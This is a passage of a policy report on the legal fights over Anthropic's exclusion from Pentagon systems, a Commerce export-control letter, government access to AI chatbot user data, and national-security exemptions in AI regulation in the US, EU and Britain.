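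The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found no causal link between it and the exclusion. The majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term that the department "deemed essential". This explanation is more convincing for the exclusion from the department's systems than it would be for the February directives. A military that insists on a contract term has an ordinary reason to stop using a supplier that rejects it, but that reason cannot explain why the housing finance regulator had to give up Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it in work unrelated to defence.

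### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different orders under different laws, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges under the 2018 act. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act but, on the present record, not under section 3252. Agencies may not enforce Trump's government-wide ban, but they can still choose another supplier for lawful reasons, such as price or quality.

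The two courts reached compatible legal results, but their accounts of the government's motives are hard to reconcile. Both considered events from the same few days and the same memo by Michael, yet one found a campaign to make an example of a critic and the other found a disagreement over a contract.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider the case, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's ruling and earlier decisions. A full-court rehearing requires a majority vote of the active judges and is rare.

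The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The exclusion remains in force unless a court suspends or overturns it. Lin's ruling can also be appealed. The government had already appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

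### The export-control letter of 12 June

Both lawsuits were still under way on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models.

Export controls usually work through public lists of goods, destinations and buyers. But the Commerce Department can also privately tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, by sending what is called an "is-informed" letter. The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the letter, without public comment or a judge's approval. In August 2022, Nvidia received a letter requiring it to get licences to sell its best AI chips to China.

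Anthropic's letter was harder to obey than one sent to a chip maker, which knows where it ships its goods. The letter also covered access to the models by foreign nationals, wherever they were. US export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A company that sells online accounts doesn't know the citizenship of most of its users, and a business customer may have employees from dozens of countries. Anthropic could not reliably tell who needed a licence, and guessing would have been reckless because wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. It switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

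The stated concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. This is serious for models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But a nationality rule is an odd remedy, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one, and a foreign spy can open an account under a false name. The most likely explanation is that export law was the quickest tool available, since the government has no general power to recall an unsafe AI model.

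Its legal basis was also questionable. In guidance going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had treated renting out computing power over the internet as a service, not an export. When a customer asks Claude a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer leaves. But a lawsuit would have been difficult. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions, which is the law Lin used to set aside the section 3252 designation. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims, but it worked with the government on the models' security instead, and access later returned.

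### Was the letter retaliation?

The timing makes the suspicion understandable. Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration on 3 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 two days later, and the letter followed within a week. In February, Trump had threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against the company, although he was talking about its conduct during the phase-out. The letter also singled out one developer, and the government did not publish it.

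The rest of the evidence points the other way. The letter came from the Commerce Department and concerned commercial models, while the contract dispute was about the Department of War's use of Claude. The stated reason for the letter was a security concern unrelated to autonomous weapons or surveillance. There is no public sign that Anthropic had to give up either of its limits to get the models back.

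Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had accepted the department's contract terms. This suggests that officials had become more worried about powerful new models in general. But the request to OpenAI was much gentler than the letter to Anthropic, so hostility may still have affected how the government treated the two companies. Establishing a clear link would require evidence like that in Lin's case, where officials wrote down their grievances. No such document about the June letter has become public.

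The letter put pressure on other developers, whatever its motive. It threatened a company's income from the general public, which can matter far more to a large AI company than a defence contract.

### Effects on the Pentagon and the industry

The exclusion under the 2018 law has applied since March, and the department's 180-day period for removing Claude ended in early September. It is less clear how far the removal went. Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but when the government opposed an injunction in Lin's court, it argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

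Meanwhile, parts of the government became more interested in Anthropic's technology. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began to deploy the model. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while another was removing older ones. This may have been a sensible exception for defensive cybersecurity work, but it still weakens the claim that no model Anthropic trains can be safe for the department to use.

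The pressure was costly for Anthropic, though perhaps less than the company had feared. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about continuing to work with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then.

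The dates only partly support the view that the designation frightened other AI companies into accepting any lawful use. Hegseth said on 24 February, before the designation, that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so some may have been willing all along. OpenAI also negotiated additional wording on surveillance in early March, while the department was completing its action against Anthropic. Evidently, a company could still ask for limits if the department was comfortable with how it asked and who would enforce them.

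Contractors give better evidence of fear. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had suffered "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and did not know what to do about products built with Claude's help. They worried that the government could do the same to them without any findings or hearing. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. These groups had an interest in the outcome, and they wrote before Lin struck down the broadest measures. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling renewed the concern. Jones (2026) reports in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups involved, objected on the day of the decision.

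The effect is hardest to measure on companies that have not yet signed a contract. Under the majority's reading, a developer's lawyers now have to warn that insisting on a limit could lead to an exclusion, with a hearing only afterwards. Some developers will drop the limit before proposing it to the department, leaving no emails for a court to examine.

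## When do governments get the data of AI users?

US law gives the police and intelligence agencies several ways to demand records about people who use AI models. Most of these powers come from public statutes, and many require a judge's approval. Access is informal when a company hands over records voluntarily, or when an agency buys similar information from someone else.

### From subpoena to emergency request

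The main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which separates the content of communications from other records about an account. For a chatbot, the content is what the user types or uploads and the model's responses. The other records include the user's name, payment details and login times.

| Route | What it reaches | Who approves it | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Basic account details and some IP addresses | Often the agency or prosecutor alone | Usually before disclosure, if the company gives notice |
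| Court order | Other records without content, such as account logs | A judge | The same, unless a judge forbids notice |
| Search warrant | Prompts, answers and files | A judge, on probable cause | The same, unless a judge forbids notice |
| National security letter | Limited account details | A senior official, not a judge | Usually only after a gag order ends |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Account records and content | The surveillance court, though under section 702 it did not approve individual targets | Rarely, mainly if prosecutors use the evidence |
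| Emergency request | Whatever the company agrees to release | The company | Often afterwards |

An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without judicial oversight, as ISRG (2025), a nonprofit that provides security certificates for websites, explains in its transparency report. National security letters don't need a judge's approval either, but according to Google they can compel a company to disclose only limited subscriber information.

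An agency preparing a warrant can ask a company to preserve a user's data that the company might otherwise routinely delete. OpenAI (2026) will preserve the data for 90 days under its policy for government requests, and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, though written long before chatbots, requires a warrant for prompts and answers, because courts have already treated search queries and entries in website forms as content. OpenAI's policy also requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The FBI still got a warrant for the prompts of a man accused of using xAI's Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman without her consent, according to Court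 Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*.

A Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 makes it harder for the government to argue that it can take chats without a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery made Google identify phones near the scene. The government argued that users who choose to share their location with Google give up their privacy in it. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, and held that demanding even two hours of location data from a technology company is a search under the Fourth Amendment. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the older rule that people lose their privacy in whatever they give a company. But the case was about location, and the Court has not ruled on chatbot conversations.

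### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In 2025, Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse websites. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and parts of the answers. The investigators included this text in a warrant application for the matching account's other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. The case is *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) calls the warrant the first known federal one for OpenAI's user data.

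Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* pointed out that the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. The investigators used them as identifying evidence. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly narrow because two people are very unlikely to have received the same long answers.

A future warrant might cover many users at once. If OpenAI can find one account from the text of a chat, it can presumably also list everyone who asked about a certain protest or drug. In 2023, the Justice Department used a warrant to demand that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the case but fought this one in secret as "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant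 Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). *Chatrie* did not decide whether such a warrant can ever be valid.

A company can also protect users by keeping less data. Warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants to Google. Google then moved location histories onto users' phones, so it no longer had them to hand over. AI companies could store chats for a shorter time or only on the user's device. Governments may resist such designs, as Britain has with its orders against encryption.

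### How often governments ask

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other records and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The total of 794 was up from 309 in the previous six months and 71 in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 requests for other records and one of ten emergency requests.

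Anthropic received far fewer requests. Between July and December 2025, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It provided data for 7 of 20 non-content requests and received no emergency requests. These figures come from the newest report listed on Anthropic's transparency page as of its July 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026).

Google's numbers are much larger, but they cover all its services and don't show how many requests concerned its Gemini chatbot. Google's *Global requests for user information* reports that governments worldwide made 236,520 requests about 510,794 accounts in the first half of 2024, and that the company provided at least some data in 82% of cases. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that an account is counted again each time it appears in a new request, so the number of accounts is not the number of people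 affected.

None of these totals includes US national security demands, which companies may publish only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, so outsiders can't tell whether either company received any.

The AI companies' totals are still tiny for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they will probably grow. Proton, which sells encrypted email and so has a commercial interest in the subject, studied a decade of US requests to older technology companies. It found that the number of accounts Google disclosed rose by 557%, according to The Star's *US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026).

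### Telling the user

Users can challenge a demand in court only if they know about it in time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise to notify users except when the law forbids it, in an emergency, or in other exceptional circumstances.

Google gave one user's data to the US government without the advance warning it had promised him. On 1 April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent Google an administrative subpoena for the account details of Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a British doctoral student at Cornell who had briefly attended a pro-Palestinian protest the year before. ICE asked Google not to tell him about the subpoena, but no court had ordered Google to keep it secret. Google missed ICE's ten-day deadline, then sent the data on 8 May and told Thomas-Johnson the same day, too late for him to object.

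Thomas-Johnson's lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked New York's attorney general to investigate. According to *Request to Investigate Google’s Promise to Notify Users Before Turning Over Data* (Trujillo, 2026), Google's lawyers said the company sometimes gives "simultaneous notice", telling users as it hands over their data, when a response is overdue. The lawyer argues in the letter that Thomas-Johnson would have won in court. That is an advocate's prediction, but Homeland Security has withdrawn similar subpoenas after other users received notice and challenged them.

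### When a company calls the police

AI companies also send the authorities information that nobody has requested. US law requires them to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Companies have mostly written their own rules for reporting users who seem to be planning violence.

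A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 drew attention to OpenAI's rule. Police say that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it after employees reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had not called the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered her second account only after police had named her as the suspect.

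OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria some months before the shooting. After consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, it decided that it might refer a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June. The letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria.

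After the shooting, ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't make changes. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised to work with the government on stricter criteria, set up a direct contact for Canadian police and get better at detecting banned users who return. Without passing a law on reporting, the government thus influenced when a private company reports people to the police.

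British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. The province alleges that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police but its leaders refused, and argues that "one telephone call" could have prevented the deaths. No court has tested these claims. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI has also declined to give the province the shooter's conversations, so the public still does not know how specific they were.

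The Tumbler Ridge case shows why referral can make sense. OpenAI's staff had already read the chats, so calling the police would have required no further monitoring. Banning the account did not stop the user from opening another, and it may have removed the company's best way of seeing what she was doing. Referral can also make sense because a chatbot company may sometimes be the only one to see a warning.

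A lower threshold for reporting users to police would catch more of the dangerous ones, but also more harmless ones, such as novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers making bad jokes. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so wrongly reporting one in 100,000 of them would send police the names of 8,000 innocent people. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) warns that lower thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a duty to report could spread to email and stored documents. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it about violent thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help.

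Geist would instead make companies publish their referral standards and how often they disclose information to the police. Outsiders could then judge whether a company's threshold for referral is too high or too low, though this would not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The main figures on OpenAI's transparency page do not include referrals over violence.

In the United States, a law requiring companies to search chats for threats could unintentionally make what they find harder to use in court. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches its own users' data, but it may apply if the company is acting for the government. Defendants could then argue that the company needed a warrant and ask a court to exclude what it found.

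### Data that agencies buy

An agency can avoid all these procedures if someone will sell it the information. A weather app, for example, may ask for a phone's location to show the local forecast. The app, or advertising software inside it, sends the coordinates to other companies along with an identifying number for the phone. Data brokers collect these records from many apps and sell access to them. The records usually have no names, but a phone that is at the same house every night is easy to connect to a person.

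The FBI has confirmed that it buys commercial location data without warrants, according to daily.dev's *Big Tech, Big Exposure*. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* may not prevent this, because it concerned data that police "demand" from a company. The government can argue that brokers sell the data willingly, and that police shouldn't need a warrant for something any advertiser can buy. The best reply is that phone owners lose the same privacy either way and probably never knew about the sale. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban most such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

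### Joining harmless records

Suppose an agency uses a language model to connect four records that nobody designed to fit together, all invented here:

- A broker's file shows that a certain phone spends its nights at 14 Elm Street, its weekdays at the county hospital and its Tuesday evenings at 220 Mill Road.
- The property register lists Dana Marsh as the owner of 14 Elm Street.
- A hospital newsletter welcomes Dana Marsh as a new pharmacist.
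- A community centre's website advertises a support group for people recovering from drug addiction, on Tuesday evenings at 220 Mill Road.

None of these records is very sensitive alone, but together they suggest that Marsh, a pharmacist who handles addictive drugs every day, is recovering from an addiction. Marsh has told no one about this, and no judge has approved a search.

Ordinary software could match the first two records by address. The newsletter and the website are harder because they are free text, which someone has to read to see why it matters. If that took an analyst ten minutes per phone, 100,000 phones would take about eight years of full-time work, so an agency would do it only for people it already suspected. A language model could do it for everyone in the file. Magnetic tape similarly made it practical for the NSA to search more of the telegrams it collected under SHAMROCK.

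The conclusion about Marsh could also be wrong. Marsh might run the support group, or the phone might belong to someone else in the house. A model's summary of thousands of cases may leave out such doubts, and an official who reads only the summary may not check. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans was aimed partly at this kind of analysis, which can be lawful at every step.

ICE already combines personal records from many sources. In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on ELITE, a tool that Palantir built for the agency. It shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and others reportedly come from a commercial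 database. People who gave their address to get medical care may have helped immigration officers find them. Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI uses lists another Palantir tool at ICE, which uses commercial language models to summarise and translate tips from the public. Neither account describes a model drawing conclusions about people from purchased location data, as one does in the Marsh example.

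## What do national-security exemptions remove?

The public can read about ICE's tool for summarising tips because Homeland Security has to publish a list of its AI uses. An intelligence agency with the same software would not have to list it. Many AI laws and policies contain a national-security exemption, which excludes military, defence or intelligence uses. An exemption can depend on who uses the AI, what they use it for or which computer system it belongs to, and some of these conditions are much easier to meet than others.

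### The European Union and the Council of Europe

Article 2 of the EU's 2024 AI Act excludes AI systems sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of organisation. A company that analyses satellite images for a defence ministry is exempt for that work, but the ministry probably isn't exempt when it uses AI to rank applicants for civilian office jobs.

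The exemption removes the act's bans, so the act does not stop an intelligence agency from scoring citizens on their social behaviour or building a facial recognition database by scraping photos from the internet. It also removes the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and hiring. Makers of such systems must otherwise test them, manage known risks, write technical documentation and report serious incidents. Many of the systems must also appear in an EU database, although the public cannot see the entries for policing. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so for now the exemption matters mostly for the bans.

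The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote a wider exemption into its AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention excludes national defence entirely, and a country need not apply it to activities "related to" protecting its national security interests. Such activities can serve other purposes too, whereas the EU's exemption requires an exclusive purpose. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the convention as having a "blanket exemption".

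A country that relies on the exemption need not assess the AI's risks to human rights, keep records that would help people challenge a decision, or put the activity under the independent oversight the convention otherwise requires. The European Commission (2025) notes that exempt activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. This condition adds little, because human rights treaties already bind the countries that signed them.

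### American rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let the people affected appeal to a human. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

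OMB's rules do not cover AI that is a component of a "national security system". By statute, the term includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, as well as any system that is classified at all times. It normally excludes routine payroll and personnel software. The inclusion of classified systems matters most for frontier models, because an agency that installs a model on a classified network removes it from OMB's rules, whatever staff use it for.

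Two further exemptions depend on which agency uses the AI. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules even for ordinary systems, though OMB encourages them to. Neither they nor the Department of War has to publish the annual list of AI uses. Under the deadlines in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the department must still publish a summary of each waiver it grants, even though it doesn't have to publish a list of the systems that might need one.

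SB 53, California's law on frontier models, regulates developers rather than users. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law creates a way to report critical safety incidents. Selling to the military does not release a company from these duties. However, an analysis by the California Assembly lists "lawful activity of the federal government" among the law's exemptions. A developer therefore has to consider whether criminals could use its model to make a biological weapon, but not what harm the US government might lawfully do with it. As with an any-lawful-use clause, the exemption's scope depends largely on the executive's own view of what is lawful.

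New York and Illinois also regulate developers' safety frameworks. States can do little more about federal use, because the Constitution generally prevents them from regulating the federal government's operations.

| | What the exemption depends on | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An exclusively military, defence or national security purpose | Bans, testing, documentation, incident reports, registration |
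| Council of Europe convention | A link to national security, or any matter of national defence | Risk assessment, records, remedies, oversight |
| OMB's rules | The system and, for some duties, the agency | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals, public list |
| California's SB 53 | Lawful activity by the federal government | The developer's duty to plan for harm from that activity |

### Three hard cases

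Suppose a developer sells the same AI system to hospitals and to an army. Under Recital 24 of the European Union's AI Act, which explains the exemption, the developer must comply with the act, but the army's own use remains exempt. The army benefits from whatever testing the developer did for the hospitals, but that testing will not have covered choosing targets, and the act does not require the army to report failures. If the developer built a separate version and sold it only to military customers, the act would not cover that version. The developer would probably still have to meet the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models, since the exemption mentions AI systems and not the models inside them.

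In the United States, a veterans' hospital that used an AI model to decide who gets treatment would have to follow OMB's rules for high-impact AI. An Army hospital would also have to follow them as long as the model was not part of a national security system, but the Army would not have to list the model publicly. If the Army put the same model into a command system, none of OMB's AI rules would apply.

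The second case is a police force that borrows an intelligence agency's facial recognition tool. The EU's AI Act does not exempt policing, so the police would have to make sure the tool complied with the act, even if the agency had built it for national security. To scan a crowd live in a public place, they would generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and a serious reason such as preventing a terrorist attack. An intelligence agency scanning the same crowd for national security would need neither under the act.

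Counterterrorism, however, is both police work and national security. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog warns that the line between national and public security is hard to draw, and suggests that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption to match earlier case law. In 2020, the EU's top court held that EU privacy law applied when governments made telecom companies keep or hand over customers' data, even for national security. A court could apply similar reasoning to an AI company that a government orders to help, but less easily to an agency that runs its own model. The Council of Europe's convention leaves even more room for dispute, because a government only has to show that the police work is related to national security.

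The police might avoid the question by asking the agency to run the tool and send them a name. They could then argue that they had never used an AI system. A defence lawyer would have trouble challenging this evidence, and might not learn that an AI tool had produced it. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* warns that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness".

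OMB's high-impact rules would normally apply to a federal police agency that ran the tool on an ordinary network, but not to one that reached it through a classified network. None of OMB's rules cover state and local police.

In the third case, an army lends its drone software to a rescue service, which uses it to look for flood victims. The EU's exemption ends as soon as the civilian use begins, even if that use lasts only a few days, and the rescue service becomes responsible for making the system comply. This may be impossible if the software counts as high-risk, because someone then has to document how it works and what data the army trained it on, and that information may be classified or may not exist.

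OMB requires a US agency that cannot see a model's code or training data to test it in other ways, such as by asking it questions and observing the answers. A rescue service could similarly measure how often the software misses a person in the water. But it could not easily find rarer faults, such as a failure to recognise people lying under debris, unless it thought to test for them.

### The limits that remain

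An exempt agency must still obey its country's constitution and, in most of Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither has a general exception for national security. The European Convention lets governments limit privacy for security reasons, but only on a legal basis and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The Council of Europe calls the European Convention "the cornerstone of all its activities", as quoted in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) by CINGO, the body that represents international NGOs at the Council.

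Secrecy makes these rights hard to enforce, because people must usually show that a government programme affected them before a court will hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to reject a challenge to section 702 surveillance, because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised it. The groups that brought the case had learned of the programme from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. If an AI model wrongly flags someone as a threat, that person is even less likely to find out why.

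EPIC also objects that President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security refers twice to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too. The memorandum cannot take away noncitizens' constitutional rights, but officials who rely on its wording might overlook them.

The laws of war apply to an attack whether or not AI helped plan it. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Investigators can often establish what a missile hit and who died, but they rarely learn what a model recommended or how long an officer spent checking the recommendation. They would need to know both to judge whether the precautions were adequate. A 1977 treaty also requires many countries to review whether new weapons are legal. The United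 States has not joined the treaty but carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. Governments don't have to publish the results, and software that only advises an officer might not count as a weapon.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

For national security systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The directive applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires realistic testing, as well as the reviews and human judgement discussed earlier. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so a model that found and attacked computer networks by itself would not need its reviews. Frontier models are closer to being able to carry out such attacks than to being able to fly a drone.

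*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions, although software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. It proposes that the definition include any software that could select and engage targets by itself once activated. A language model that directed drones this way would then need review even if no individual drone was autonomous, but a model that only proposed targets to an officer would still fall outside the definition. Tan prefers tighter definitions to a complete rewrite, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

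There is still no public report that the department has issued the update Trump ordered, so the 2023 version remains the latest one available. He also ordered annual reviews, which could help the directive keep up with AI but also give the department a regular opportunity to loosen it. Congress could make part of the directive permanent. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

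### Legislatures and inspectors

Legislators and inspectors can see secrets that courts and journalists usually can't. US law requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and Congress can refuse to fund a programme. But committee members have few cleared staff, rely heavily on agencies for information and normally can't discuss that information in public. They may also not know what to ask about a model that an agency has presented as ordinary office software.

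Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can demand documents and interview staff. They are probably best placed to find out whether an agency tested a model or ignored its failures. But the secretary of defence may stop the department's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security. Congress must receive an explanation within 30 days. A president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

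### Do secret uses need less review, or more?

Governments give several reasons for the exemptions. The EU exempts national security partly because its treaties leave that responsibility solely to member states. It also considers international law more suitable than product-safety rules for governing military action. The practical reasons are just as serious. A public register would help adversaries learn what an army can do, an incident report could reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it, and a right of appeal could alert a spy. Trump also argued in his June memorandum that American forces must avoid unnecessary delays because the country's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

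Critics reply that secret uses need more review. If a hospital's model makes mistakes, patients complain, doctors notice and journalists investigate. An intelligence agency's model has none of these outside checks, so an error can continue until someone inside the agency looks for it. EPIC also objects that Trump's memorandum cancelled the Biden framework without replacing it.

The critics' argument is strongest for duties that an agency can carry out in secret. A public list of AI uses could endanger an operation, but testing a model, recording the results and having a colleague review them would not. The independent reviewer OMB requires works inside the agency, so the job could go to someone with a security clearance. Such reviews take time, and few people have both the clearance and the technical knowledge. An agency could use waivers in emergencies, as civilian agencies already do.

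Agencies can publish some information about AI uses they keep secret. When a civilian agency withholds an AI use from its public list, OMB requires it to publish the number of withheld uses with waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. Agencies may not withhold information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Intelligence agencies could publish similar totals without naming any systems. Trump told officials to make the new policy for national security systems as consistent with the civilian rules as is "appropriate", which leaves them free to include or omit these requirements.

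## How does access work outside the United States?

Britain, Australia and China each have a law that can make technology companies help the country's security services. These laws date from 2016 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so how they apply to an AI company is partly open to interpretation. France has obtained AI for its armed forces through a contract with a French developer. India relies heavily on foreign models, and lost access to two of them overnight in June 2026.

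| | Published terms | Independent approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British notice to a technology company | The law is public, the notice is secret | A judicial commissioner | Not allowed, but the company can seek a review and go to a tribunal |
| British memorandum with an AI company | Yes | None | Allowed |
| Australian voluntary request | The law is public, the request is secret | None | Allowed |
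| Australian compulsory notice | The law is public, the notice is secret | None | Not allowed, but the company can go to court |
| Chinese request for help with intelligence work | The law is public, the request is secret | None | No clear right |
| French defence contract with Mistral | In outline | None known | Allowed in principle |

### British notices

A technical capability notice orders a company to keep the ability to help with future investigations. The police or an intelligence agency still needs a warrant or other authorisation to get anyone's data. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The notice can require a company to remove encryption it applied itself, and the minister can send notices to companies abroad.

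The commissioner has less power than a judge deciding the matter afresh. Under Part 9 of the act, the commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles of judicial review, which mainly test whether a decision was lawful and reasonable. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to decide instead.

The minister must consult the company before giving it a notice, and must consider the cost, the technical difficulty and the number of users affected. A company that objects can refer the notice back for review. It need not comply with the disputed part during the review, but it may not change its service in a way that would make it less able to help. It therefore could not quickly introduce stronger encryption before the review ends.

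The company needs the minister's permission to tell anyone that the notice exists, and the government can enforce both the secrecy and the notice in court. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds new requirements.

These rules apply to "telecommunications operators", which the act defines broadly enough to cover many online services. A chatbot company probably qualifies, although no public ruling confirms it. A notice could then require the company to keep conversations in a form it can read, so it could not let users hold the only encryption keys to their chats.

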